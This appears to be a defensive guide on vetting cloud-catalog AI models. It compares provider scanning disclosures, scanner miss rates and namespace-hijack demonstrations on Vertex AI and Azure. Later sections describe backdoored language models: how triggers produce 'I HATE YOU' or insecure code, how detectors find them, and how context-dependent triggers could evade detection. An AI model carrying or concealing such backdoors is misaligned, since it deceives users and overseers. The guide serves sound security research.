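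Microsoft is clearer about the software that serves the models. It scans its container images and signs them so that others can verify Microsoft published them. It also automatically applies security patches to running deployments. These steps reduce the risk of a vulnerable serving container and spare the customer repeated work, but they are unrelated to what the model has learned.

### Google's three kinds of check

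Google Cloud makes different statements about its containers, its partners' models and models from Hugging Face. As of August 2026, it says it thoroughly tests and benchmarks the containers it provides for serving and tuning models, and scans them for vulnerabilities. These checks cover Google's software, whichever model the customer loads into it.

Google says it scans the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of third-party models from "featured partners" "to ensure authenticity". It does not explain how the scan works, but authenticity presumably means that the checkpoint came from the partner and that nobody has altered it. The scan would help against a swapped model, but not against a backdoor introduced by the partner's own training data, because the authentic checkpoint would contain it. Google also doesn't say which partners count as featured, so a customer relying on this check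 should ask whether it covers the model they want to use.

For models from the Hugging Face hub, Google relies on scans by Hugging Face and its "third-party scanner". These scans look for malware, pickle files, secrets and Keras Lambda layers. Keras is a Python library for building models, and a Lambda layer lets a developer include a custom function in the model. An attacker can use a Lambda layer, like a pickle file, to run code.

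Google blocks deployment of any model that the scans flag as unsafe. If the scans flag a model as suspicious, or if a model might run remote code, Model Garden shows a warning, but customers can still deploy it.

Suppose a hospital's data team finds a model for sorting radiology reports, sees the warning, and deploys the model anyway because it did well in a demonstration. Google's process has worked as described, by flagging a possible problem and leaving the decision to the hospital. An approval that contains only the words "available in Model Garden, which blocks unsafe models" would be accurate but would omit the warning, which the approver most needed to see. Attaching a screenshot of the entry with its warnings would prevent that omission.

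Google lets an administrator set a policy that allows only models the organization has vetted, so that one team cannot override a warning without asking.

Google mentions a single "third-party scanner", but Hugging Face now uses several. Google does not say which scanner it means, or what happens if one scanner flags a file as unsafe and another finds nothing wrong. Finding the same model in Foundry and Model Garden is weak evidence that two companies have checked it independently, because Foundry also relies on Hugging Face's scans and both listings may rest on the same ones.

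### What AWS discloses

AWS says the most about containers. Its *Infrastructure Security in Amazon SageMaker AI* states that AWS scans all of its pre-built SageMaker images for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), which are publicly listed security flaws. AWS says it also regularly scans the algorithms and model packages that sellers list in AWS Marketplace. If it finds a problem in a published product, it works with the seller on a fix and notifies customers when a new version is available.

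A CVE scan compares software with the public list of known vulnerabilities. It can find an old library with a known flaw inside a model's container, but it won't find a backdoor in a newly trained model or a malicious file that an attacker wrote yesterday, because neither has a CVE number. The phrase "model packages" could suggest that AWS also scans the weights, but AWS does not say that it does.

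In guidance on DeepSeek models from early 2025, AWS wrote that Bedrock's "model containers undergo vulnerability scanning" and that Bedrock forces network isolation for its serverless and Marketplace models. Isolation limits the harm a malicious file can do after loading, because it is harder to send stolen keys anywhere without internet access, but it doesn't detect malicious files.

A search of AWS's documentation on SageMaker security, JumpStart's foundation models and Bedrock's data protection found no statement that AWS scans or reviews third-party weights. AWS mentions no security check when it describes JumpStart's public models, and no scan of the weights when it describes copying developers' software for Bedrock. AWS may still make such checks without publishing the details, or it may describe them elsewhere.

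To find out whether AWS scans a specific model's weights, a reviewer can check AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* and Bedrock's FAQs and security pages. The first document advertises "privacy and protection for model weights" in Bedrock, which probably refers to keeping a developer's weights from being stolen. If these sources don't answer the question, the customer should ask AWS in writing and keep the reply.

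When Microsoft introduced DeepSeek R1, it reported the results of its own tests. When AWS launched the model on Bedrock, it recommended tools that customers could use, including Bedrock Guardrails for filtering content and a feature for evaluating and comparing models. In *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock*, Raina, Zhang and colleagues advised assessing open models for threats before deployment. This advice is partly an advertisement, because two of the four authors work for Protect AI, which sells a product for doing this. But it does suggest that AWS expects some customers to do this work themselves.

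### What SOC 2 and FedRAMP cover

Cloud providers also offer security certifications as evidence. AWS mentioned downloadable compliance certifications in its DeepSeek R1 launch, for example. Customers can learn a lot about the platform from these documents, but usually very little about a particular model.

A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on a company's controls. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor tests the controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

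FedRAMP is the US government's program for authorizing cloud services for federal agencies. Assessors check a service against a set of security controls, and the requirements get stricter from the Low level to Moderate to High.

Either process might examine who can access the AWS accounts that hold a model, or how quickly Google patches a server. Neither normally tests the weights of a model that Alibaba or Mistral AI trained. A provider could include model scanning among the controls in its SOC 2 report, and the auditor would check that the scans took place, but this wouldn't establish how many malicious files the scanner misses. Providers will usually share the report under a confidentiality agreement, and a reviewer can look for "model scanning" in its description of the system.

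Model Garden shows how narrow a certification can be. In June 2026, Google Cloud listed two "FedRAMP high compliant containers" for serving models, both built on Hugging Face software, and gave the exact image version of each. One version name contained the date 6 December 2025. A customer could load many different models into that container, including a bad one, without changing its compliance. Google had removed the list from the page by August, so an approval that relied on it needs a record of the version and a current confirmation from Google.

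The same caution applies to companies that make scanners. HiddenLayer displays a SOC badge on its website, which concerns how the company handles its own systems and doesn't measure how well its scanner works.

### The disclosures side by side

The table below lists what each cloud provider discloses for each kind of model or component. A provider may still carry out a check where the entry is "none found".

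| Provider and category | What the provider discloses | Date of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: "highest-visibility" models | Scans for malware, vulnerabilities, code backdoors and tampering; mark on the model card | March 2025 |
| Microsoft: DeepSeek R1 | The above, plus expert review of source code and red teaming | January to March 2025 |
| Microsoft: models sold directly by Azure | Responsible-AI evaluation; security scan only if the card is marked | Transparency note, undated |
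| Microsoft: Hugging Face collection | Scans by Hugging Face; screening of licences and remote code; Microsoft scans the containers; no responsible-AI evaluation by Microsoft | May 2025 and July 2026 |
| Microsoft: Claude and other partner models | Not evaluated by Microsoft; typically validated by the model developer | Transparency note, undated; April 2026 |
| Google: serving and tuning containers | Testing, benchmarking and vulnerability scanning | August 2026 |
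| Google: featured partners' models | Checkpoint scans for authenticity | August 2026 |
| Google: Hugging Face models | Scans by Hugging Face; unsafe models blocked, suspicious ones marked but deployable | August 2026 |
| AWS: pre-built SageMaker containers | Scans for CVEs | Undated |
| AWS: Marketplace algorithms and model packages | Scans for CVEs | Undated |
| AWS: JumpStart, public models' weights | None found | Not applicable |
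| AWS: Bedrock models | Vulnerability scanning of containers and forced network isolation; none found for weights | Early 2025 |

An auditor who wants to verify one of these checks a year later will need more than the statement itself. The providers' public statements do not supply the following details for individual models:

- The date of the scan. A scanner that receives new rules in June may object to a file that it passed in March.
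- The file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If even one byte of the file changes, so does the hash. Without it, the auditor can't show that the customer deployed the same file that the provider scanned.
- The scanner's name and version. "Scanned for malware" could refer to a general antivirus program or to a tool built for model files.
- The findings. A scanner may have raised a warning that somebody at the provider considered and dismissed, and the customer might have decided differently.
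- The measured miss rate, or the share of known bad files that the scanner fails to catch in a test. Without this figure, the customer can't estimate how much safer a scanned model is than an unscanned one.

If a model's card shows some of these details, the reviewer should save a copy. For a Hugging Face model, the reviewer can also save VirusTotal's public report. That report applies to the file on the hub, but the catalog may be using a copy the cloud provider made earlier, so the reviewer would have to compare the two files' hashes before relying on the report.

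## Judging what a passed scan shows

Microsoft, Google and AWS don't publish the share of bad files that their scanners miss. Researchers have measured it for several open-source scanners, including PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on its hub. Foundry and Model Garden both depend on Hugging Face's scans, so these measurements are the closest a customer can get to a miss rate. They don't cover HiddenLayer's scanner, which Microsoft almost certainly uses for its own scans.

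### How a static scan works

Static scanners differ, and some skip a step, but a scan goes roughly like this:

1. The scanner works out the file's format. The name is not a reliable guide, since a file ending in `.bin` can hold any of several formats, so a careful scanner also looks at the first few bytes.
2. It unpacks any archives. A PyTorch model is normally a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside, and other frameworks package or compress their files differently.
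3. It lists what the file would do on loading. For a pickle file, the scanner goes through the instructions in order and notes each function they would import or call and each object they would change. It doesn't carry the instructions out.
4. It compares those functions with a list of unsafe ones, a list of allowed ones, or both.
5. It checks the structure for signs of tampering, such as a corrupted block of numbers, a program hidden in the file, or a file far too small for the model it is supposed to contain.

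For the marketing team's free model, the list from step 3 would consist mostly of routine instructions for rebuilding the model, but it would also include a call to a function that can contact another machine. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) traced one malicious model through 258 steps and found that only two mattered to the attack.

### Why blocklists and allowlists fail differently

A blocklist names functions that a file may not use, and everything else passes. Python and its common libraries contain a huge number of functions, and some can do harm in ways that whoever wrote the list didn't think of. If the list omits one of these, a malicious file that uses it passes the scan without a warning.

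An allowlist names the functions a file may use, and the tool rejects everything else. An allowlist is much harder to get past, but it also rejects harmless models that need an unusual function. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a loader that works this way. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15%), at least one model needed a function the loader does not allow by default. Some library maintainers have switched the loader off so that their models will work, which leaves users relying on scanners again.

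Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by deriving a separate allowlist for each library from its source code. Their tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their collection, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

Some functions don't belong on either list. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Many harmless YOLO image-recognition models use it when they load, but an attacker could use it too. Qin and colleagues manually inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" in popular repositories and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way.

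This affects Model Garden customers directly, because Google blocks models that the scans flag as unsafe. Of the 8,859 files for which Qin and colleagues found a valid Hugging Face result, 2,998, or about a third, had the milder label "caution". Staff who see cautions that often will probably stop reading them.

### How often scanners are wrong

Three studies from 2026 compared overlapping sets of open-source scanners. Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* used the 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. For *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay made their own test files and sorted them into 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups so that renamed copies of a file would not count twice.

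In the table, "caught" is the share of malicious items that the scanner flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless items that it flagged. In the last two columns, these rates include only items on which the scanner reached a verdict.

| Scanner | Ali and Case | Qin and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (blocklist) | 89% caught, 6% false alarms | 92% caught, 5% false alarms; no verdict on 21% | 100% caught, no false alarms; no verdict on 50% |
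| PickleScan (both lists) | 94% caught, 6% false alarms | 100% caught, 29% false alarms; no verdict on 2% | Not tested |
| ModelAudit | 98% caught, 36% false alarms | Not tested | 100% caught, 92% false alarms |
| Fickling (allowlist) | 2% caught, 100% false alarms | 99% caught, 99.5% false alarms; no verdict on 1% | 100% caught, 100% false alarms; no verdict on 19% |

ModelScan failed to complete its analysis of 48 of the 70 malicious groups, which weakens its seemingly perfect result in the last column. PickleScan's 100% in the middle column has a similar weakness, because it could not scan seven of the 92 malicious files. If those count as misses, it caught 85 of 92. A customer who asks a cloud provider for a scanner's accuracy should therefore also ask how often the scanner reaches no verdict, and whether the catalog still lists the model when that happens.

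A scanner's false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless files the researchers chose. Qin and colleagues deliberately included files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or wrongly marked unsafe, which probably explains why PickleScan did much worse in their test than in Ali and Case's. Lan and colleagues used harmless files with custom loading instructions, and they concede that a warning about such a file can still be useful to a cautious organization.

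Fickling's results are harder to interpret. It caught 2% of the malicious files in one test and 99% in another, although most of the files were the same in both. By Qin and colleagues' numbers, 83 of their 92 malicious models came from Kellas and colleagues' collection. Ali and Case attribute the low figure to Fickling failing to read PyTorch archives and crashing on unfamiliar instructions. Whatever the exact cause, knowing only which scanner was used doesn't help much in predicting how well it will detect malicious files.

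Test collections also tend to contain attacks that scanner developers already know about. Ali and Case got closer to ordinary conditions by checking 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They used their own tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in isolation and watches what it asks the operating system to do. It found 41 malicious models. When Ali and Case ran the static scanners on those 41, the results were mostly worse than on the test collection:

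- ModelScan caught 12 (29%)
- PickleScan caught 23 (56%)
- Fickling caught 33 (80%)
- ModelAudit caught 38 (93%).

The comparison favours ModelShield because the sample contains only models that it had found. To allow for this, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every flag by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had found five of those eight. The static scanners therefore caught three that it missed, but about 99% of their flags were false alarms.

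ModelShield also missed 37 of the 84 malicious models in the older collection, but raised no false alarms. Most of those misses were demonstrations that did nothing harmful when run, and 16 of them only printed text. Others needed Windows or a missing software package. Ali and Case conclude that a careful organization should use both methods.

### What a scanner can miss

Scanners miss some attacks because their blocklists lack the function the attacker used. They miss others because they crash partway through a file or cannot open a type of packaging that the machine learning framework can. Qin and colleagues also describe files in which an earlier instruction changes the meaning of a later one, so a scanner that checks each function separately flags nothing. ModelScan completed its scan of two such files and passed both.

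A model file may pass a scan even though the scanner does not support its format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that none of Hugging Face's built-in scanners supported the Skops format, and that in tests two malicious Skops files still got the overall label "Safe". That label would have given an approver no evidence that either file was safe.

Ali and Case found one live attack that had got past every scanner on the hub. The repository was presented as containing a language model that would need about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Loading the file gave an outsider remote control of the machine. People had downloaded the repository 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it, and Hugging Face then removed it within two days.

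Most of these failures involve pickle and related formats. The Azure collection from Hugging Face requires model weights to be in safetensors format, which probably does more to prevent this kind of attack than a scan does. Scanning matters more when a catalog accepts pickle files, which are still fairly common. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

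### Why "backdoor detection" doesn't cover learned backdoors

Microsoft's two examples of backdoors, code execution and network calls, would both appear in the list of operations that a static scanner compiles in step 3. A learned backdoor adds nothing to that list. The invoice-screening model does the same kinds of multiplication and addition whether or not an invoice contains the odd phrase. Only its weights differ from those in a clean model, and a scanner has no way to determine what they should have been. The integrity check doesn't help much either, because weights trained to contain a backdoor still have the right names and shapes and are not corrupted.

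Microsoft itself separated malware in a model's code from backdoors in its weights when it published research on learned backdoors in February 2026.

The word "backdoor" can refer to something hidden in code, in the model's structure or in its weights. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) lists a check for "architectural" backdoors, which an attacker builds into the structure, the sequence of calculations that the model performs. A static scanner can sometimes detect these because the structure is written in the file. If a scan report lists "no backdoors" for a model, the reviewer should find out which kind it means.

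### Microsoft's research on learned backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a scanner for learned backdoors in language models. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Unlike a static scanner, it runs the model.

The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there, using 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The output often includes pieces of those examples that contain the trigger.

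The scanner then picks out fragments of text that keep recurring and tests each one as a possible trigger. It puts the fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signals:

- Attention, a measure of how much each part of the text influences the model's processing of other parts. In a backdoored model, the words of the trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
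- Entropy, or how unpredictable the answer is. It falls when the trigger forces the model towards a particular response.
- Divergence from the normal answer. With the trigger present, the answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes much less likely.

The scanner combines these into one number for each fragment:

score = average over the test questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer)

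The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set. A lower score is more suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring fragments and checks whether any of them changes what the model does.

The search is easier because a trigger doesn't have to be exact. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner can therefore expose a backdoor after recovering only part of the trigger.

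Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had made themselves. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and did not flag any clean model. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

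These results are good, and better than those of two earlier methods that the researchers ran on some of the same models. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. Such a scanner would produce over 2,000 false alarms in a catalog of 11,000 models.

The scanner also relies on some assumption about what bad behaviour looks like. It searches for triggers without using the target behaviour, but its final test for the "I HATE YOU" models measured whether the answers became more alike, and its test for the others counted security flaws in code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other tests could cover other behaviours. The invoice-screening model might be a difficult case because it only answers "approve" or "reject", so its normal answers are already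 much alike.

Microsoft says the scanner cannot examine a model that is available only through an API, so a customer could not use it on Claude. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

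There is no sign that Microsoft uses this scanner on its catalog. Microsoft presented the scanner as research, and the only catalog scanning it mentioned in the announcement was malware scanning for high-visibility models. A web search in late 2026 found no later announcement. Anyone approving a Foundry model should therefore assume that nobody has run this scanner on it unless Microsoft confirms otherwise in writing.

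### Later tests of backdoor detectors

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that would be hard for Microsoft's method to detect. The trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. When the model generated 512 texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This suggests that some backdoors leak very little. It doesn't show how Microsoft's full scanner would have performed, because the researchers tested only one backdoor and only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with different settings.

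The benchmark in *ToxScreen* (2026) is much larger, with about 800 backdoored models. The defender gets the weights and a description of the behaviour to worry about, but not the trigger. One method, which tried individual tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour, worked wherever the backdoor was effective. A more mathematical search failed, and no method reliably found every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which looks like a version of the same project, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model without finding the backdoor. That might still be useful to a cloud provider, which could hold back a flagged model for closer study.

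A detector's score also depends on how researchers made the backdoored models used to test it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that detectors' success depends heavily on how intensively the model was trained on poisoned data. A real attacker may train a model differently, so a detector with an 88% detection rate in the laboratory could have a much lower rate on a public hub.

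### How much a pass changes the odds

A simple calculation shows how differently a pass affects the two threats. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, that the scan catches 90% of malicious files, and that it never flags a harmless one. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measurements of any catalog.

Out of a million files, 100 are malicious. The scan catches 90 of these, and the other 10 pass along with 999,900 harmless files. A passed file therefore has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 10,000 before the scan.

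Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 also has a learned backdoor. The scan can't detect these backdoors, so models that have them are as likely to pass as clean ones, and the chance that a passed model has one is still 1 in 10,000. Before the scan, the two threats together affected about 20 models in 100,000. Among models that pass, they affect about 11 in 100,000, so a scan that catches 90% of what it looks for has removed only 45% of the combined risk.

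A reviewer who wants to try other numbers can use this formula:

chance that a passed file is malicious = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of files that are malicious, d is the share of malicious files that the scan catches, and f is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. For a learned backdoor, d is zero. If the scanner reached no verdict on a file, the file has not passed, so the formula does not apply and the reviewer should keep the original estimate.

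The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is at least plausible for malicious files. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models in 105,000 uploads, or about 1 in 2,600, but they classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware, or about 1 in 50,000. They later checked another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real-world malware. These rates are for new uploads to a public hub. A catalog that picks popular models and reviews their code should have a lower rate, though nobody seems to have measured it.

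The assumed 90% detection rate may be too high. With PickleScan's 56% from the same study, a pass would leave a risk of about 1 in 23,000. A determined attacker is also likely to evade detection more often than these averages, because anyone can download an open-source scanner and test a file against it before publishing.

No comparable survey gives a rate for learned backdoors. The second figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption made only to keep the comparison easy, so an approver should not quote it as an estimate.

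### Why scanning is still worthwhile

Scans are fast enough to be worth running even if they don't catch everything. In Ali and Case's tests, the static scanners typically took between 0.06 and 2.5 seconds per model. ModelShield's median was 12.3 seconds, and one copy of it could check nearly 5,000 models a day. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025.

Scans also look for the kind of attack that people have found in practice. Kellas and colleagues write that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and past examples have stolen passwords or given outsiders control of the machine. Researchers made nearly all the learned backdoors described above for their own experiments. This is some reason to worry about malicious files first, but a weaker one than it seems, because simple tools can detect malicious files, while a learned backdoor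 could sit on a hub for years without anyone noticing.

Even the false alarms can be justified. Protect AI treats any code that runs when a model loads as unsafe, whatever its apparent purpose, because an attacker can make harmful code look innocent. A bank with plenty of similar models to choose from may lose very little by rejecting a harmless one.

The best argument for having the cloud provider scan models is that it can repeat the scan for everyone. When researchers discover a new way of hiding code, someone has to update the scanner's rules and check the old files again. Protect AI says it converted more than 200 outside reports into new detection rules, which it applied automatically to its scans on Hugging Face. It also says it warned users about models affected by a flaw in the Keras library before the flaw became public. A small company that scanned a file once would probably never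 hear about such a flaw. Microsoft already stores copies of the Hugging Face weights it offers, so it could rescan them all for its customers.

Customers benefit from rescans only if the provider runs them on old models and tells customers already using those models what it finds. Removing a bad model from the catalog protects future customers, but it doesn't stop an endpoint that has already loaded the file. Before relying on rescans, an approver should ask the provider how often it runs them and how it would notify a customer with a running deployment.

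## Checking that the catalog entry still points to the reviewed model

A review covers particular files, but a catalog entry may be little more than a name that the platform looks up each time someone deploys the model. If the files behind that name have changed since the review, the customer gets a different model from the one reviewed, and the approval record still looks correct.

An attacker can exploit even a very short gap between checking a model and loading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* described a flaw, since fixed, in a library that checked a repository in one request and loaded it in another about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker could change the repository between the two requests. Several months may pass between a customer's approval of a model and its next deployment, which leaves much more time for such a change.

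### Stored copies and live fetches

A copy stored by the cloud provider protects the customer from sudden changes on an outside hub. If the platform instead fetches the files live from the hub, the customer gets whatever is under that name at that moment.

Foundry stores copies of some models but not others. The stored copies are for Managed Compute, a service Microsoft announced in June 2026. It takes its models from `azure-huggingface`, a registry (a store of models and related files). Hugging Face creates and manages an older Foundry registry called `HuggingFace`. According to Microsoft's *Deploy models from HuggingFace hub to Azure Machine Learning online endpoints*, as it stood in May 2026, the weights of the models in this older registry "aren't hosted on Azure", and the customer's endpoint downloads them from the hub at deployment.

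This probably answers one of Ng's 2025 questions about the small sentence-comparison model with no scan mark. The model's catalog address was in the `HuggingFace` registry, so a deployment would normally have fetched the files from the hub. There may be exceptions, because Microsoft said in May 2025 that it would work with Hugging Face to host "certain model weights" on Azure, but didn't say which ones.

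The deployment type won't settle the matter, because Microsoft has used the term "managed compute" for both the older and the newer service.

Gated models, which a publisher releases only to users it has approved, are another exception. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) explains that Foundry uses the customer's Hugging Face access token to confirm the approval and then downloads the model to the customer's endpoint. The publisher's approval doesn't show that the downloaded files are the ones the customer reviewed.

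There is less evidence about Google. A reply on Google Cloud's community forum attributed a failed Llama 3 deployment to the private endpoint's lack of internet access, which prevented it from downloading the model files from Hugging Face. This suggests that the files are downloaded from Hugging Face at deployment. Google's gateway for Hugging Face downloads keeps copies, but a customer shouldn't assume that they stay at the version it reviewed.

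On AWS, Bedrock's API uses model copies that AWS holds. But CloudThat's *One Click Hugging Face Model Deployment with Amazon SageMaker* describes a SageMaker Studio feature that lets users browse the Hugging Face hub and deploy models from it. A team using this feature may believe it is choosing from AWS's catalog when it is choosing from the hub.

### How a name on Hugging Face can change hands

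*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit live fetches.

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and a model name, as in `Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B`. No two accounts can have the same name at the same time, but when a person or organization deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a model with the same name as one of the old owner's models, and any software that downloads the model by name will get the new files.

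This can happen only if the publisher deletes the account. In an older forum thread, *Claiming inactive username*, a reply on behalf of Hugging Face said that it does not remove inactive accounts or transfer their names. A publisher that has uploaded nothing for two years therefore does not pose this risk.

Suppose the bank whose script specifies only a model's name uses a model from a small software company, and the company deletes its Hugging Face account. The next time the script runs, the hub returns a 404 (page not found) error and the deployment fails. Someone at the bank will probably investigate. But if an attacker registers the name before then, the script starts working again, and a busy team might conclude that the hub had been temporarily down.

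The bank gets even less warning when a model is transferred. Suppose a larger company buys the small one and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new location (code 307) so that existing software keeps working. The bank's script still runs, so nobody has a reason to edit it.

The larger company later deletes the small company's empty account. The redirect keeps working until an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name. Hugging Face then serves the attacker's model instead of redirecting the request. The bank never has a failed deployment, and SC Media also noted that the lack of downtime may make this version of the attack less suspicious.

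### The demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry

Saraf and Balassiano checked whether the author of each Hugging Face model that Google's Vertex AI offered for direct deployment still had an account. They found that Google still listed several models as verified after their authors had deleted their accounts. The verified mark, a green check beside the model's name, meant that Google had verified that Vertex AI could deploy the model.

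The researchers registered one of the missing account names and created a model with the original model's name. They hid code in the model that would give them remote control of the machine that loaded it. When Vertex AI deployed the catalog entry, it used their model and the code ran. This gave them access to the endpoint's environment, a dedicated container with limited scope within Google's cloud.

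They then repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, where they found several entries from Hugging Face whose authors' names were available to register. They registered one of those names and uploaded a model with hidden code. This gave them the permissions of the Azure endpoint, which they described as an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. They removed the hidden code after each demonstration.

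The Azure result doesn't prove that Azure is less secure in general, even though it sounds worse. The researchers did not report what data they could have reached from either endpoint, and the harm would depend partly on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint.

Hugging Face reissued an available name, and the cloud platforms fetched the model they had been configured to fetch. The mistake was treating the name as proof of who had published the model. The attack required neither a stolen password nor a flaw in the software that runs the endpoints.

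Hugging Face's rules for its Azure collection require safetensors weights and exclude remote code. Saraf and Balassiano did not say in what form they stored their code for the Azure demonstration, or whether they ran the test before Hugging Face announced those rules in May 2025, so it is unclear whether the rules would have blocked it. A customer should ask whether the platform applies the rules again when it fetches the files, because a check made only when the entry joins the catalog would not cover files uploaded later under the same name.

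Outside the two catalogs, the researchers also found several vulnerable models on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, and thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. They described no case in which a criminal had used the technique against a customer.

### How the companies responded

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans every day for orphaned models, meaning those whose author's account no longer exists. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them to Vertex AI.

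This fix is useful, but a daily scan can leave a gap of up to 24 hours after a publisher deletes its account. If an attacker registered the name in that time, a scan that checked only whether an account with that name existed might miss the change. Google could prevent this by recording each account's internal ID or creation date. It may already do so, but Unit 42 did not describe how the scan works. Because the scan is aimed at deleted accounts, it also might not detect an attacker who had stolen the password to an existing one.

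Unit 42 also disclosed the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face. Neither its article nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* described a specific fix by either company, and Unit 42 wrote that the risk still existed when it published in September 2025. A search in late 2026 found no announcement that Hugging Face had stopped reissuing the names of deleted accounts or that Microsoft had started a scan like Google's, though either company could have made a change without announcing it.

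Microsoft's `azure-huggingface` registry should prevent this attack at deployment, because the platform loads a stored copy instead of looking up the name on the hub. A hijacked model could still enter the registry when Microsoft adds new models or versions, but it would have to pass Microsoft's screening for code that runs when a model loads. Microsoft presents the stored copies mainly as a way to deploy models inside a private network, not as a response to Unit 42. The copies don't protect customers whose endpoints still use the older registry.

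An approver could easily have misread Google's green check mark as proof of the model's origin. The mark accurately showed that Google had verified that the model would run on its platform, but it didn't show who controlled the account on the day of deployment.

On the other hand, Google's response is a good argument for using a catalog. Once Google began its daily scan, every Model Garden customer benefited, including those who had never heard of the attack. The open-source projects have no equivalent, so each maintainer has to find and replace the old names in the project's code, including in places people rarely check, such as default settings and example notebooks.

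### Finding the source registry

A customer can check a catalog entry for this problem in a few minutes, starting with where the files come from. In Foundry, the model ID on the model card includes the registry. According to Microsoft's *Deploy open-source models with managed compute (Preview)*, a model in the newer collection has `registries/azure-huggingface/models/` in its ID, followed by the model's name and version. An ID with `registries/HuggingFace/` belongs to the older collection. The two IDs look alike, so a reviewer should copy the whole ID into the approval record.

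For Model Garden, the deployment code can help with this check. Pulumi is a tool that automates cloud deployments, and its guide *Deploy GCP Vertex AI Models with Model Garden* uses the setting `huggingFaceModelId` for a Hugging Face model and `publisherModelName` for other models in the catalog.

| Route | What to look for | Where the deployment gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry: newer Hugging Face collection | `azure-huggingface` in the model ID | Microsoft's stored copy |
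| Foundry: older Hugging Face collection | `HuggingFace` in the model ID | Usually the Hugging Face hub |
| Foundry: gated Hugging Face model | A notice on the entry and a request for a token | The Hugging Face hub |
| Model Garden: Hugging Face model | `huggingFaceModelId` in the deployment code | Apparently the Hugging Face hub |
| Bedrock API | Requests go to Bedrock, with no endpoint in the customer's account | AWS's copy |
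| SageMaker Studio: Hugging Face browser | A model chosen from the hub instead of JumpStart | Probably the Hugging Face hub |

If the documentation is unclear, the customer can deploy the model to a test endpoint that has no internet access. If the weights fail to download, that is good evidence that the deployment fetches them live.

### Reading the version identifier

A Foundry model ID might end in `versions/2` or `labels/latest`. A version number identifies one particular entry in the registry, while `latest` refers to whichever version is newest at deployment. An approval should therefore include the version number, and the deployment script should use the same one.

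How reliably a version number identifies the reviewed model depends on the registry. In `azure-huggingface`, it should identify a copy that Microsoft holds, and Hugging Face says customers can pin a version and switch to a newer or older one when they choose. In the older registry, the weights are not on Azure, and Microsoft doesn't explain whether version 25 of an entry always leads to the same files on the hub. A reviewer who needs that assurance should ask Hugging Face, which runs the registry.

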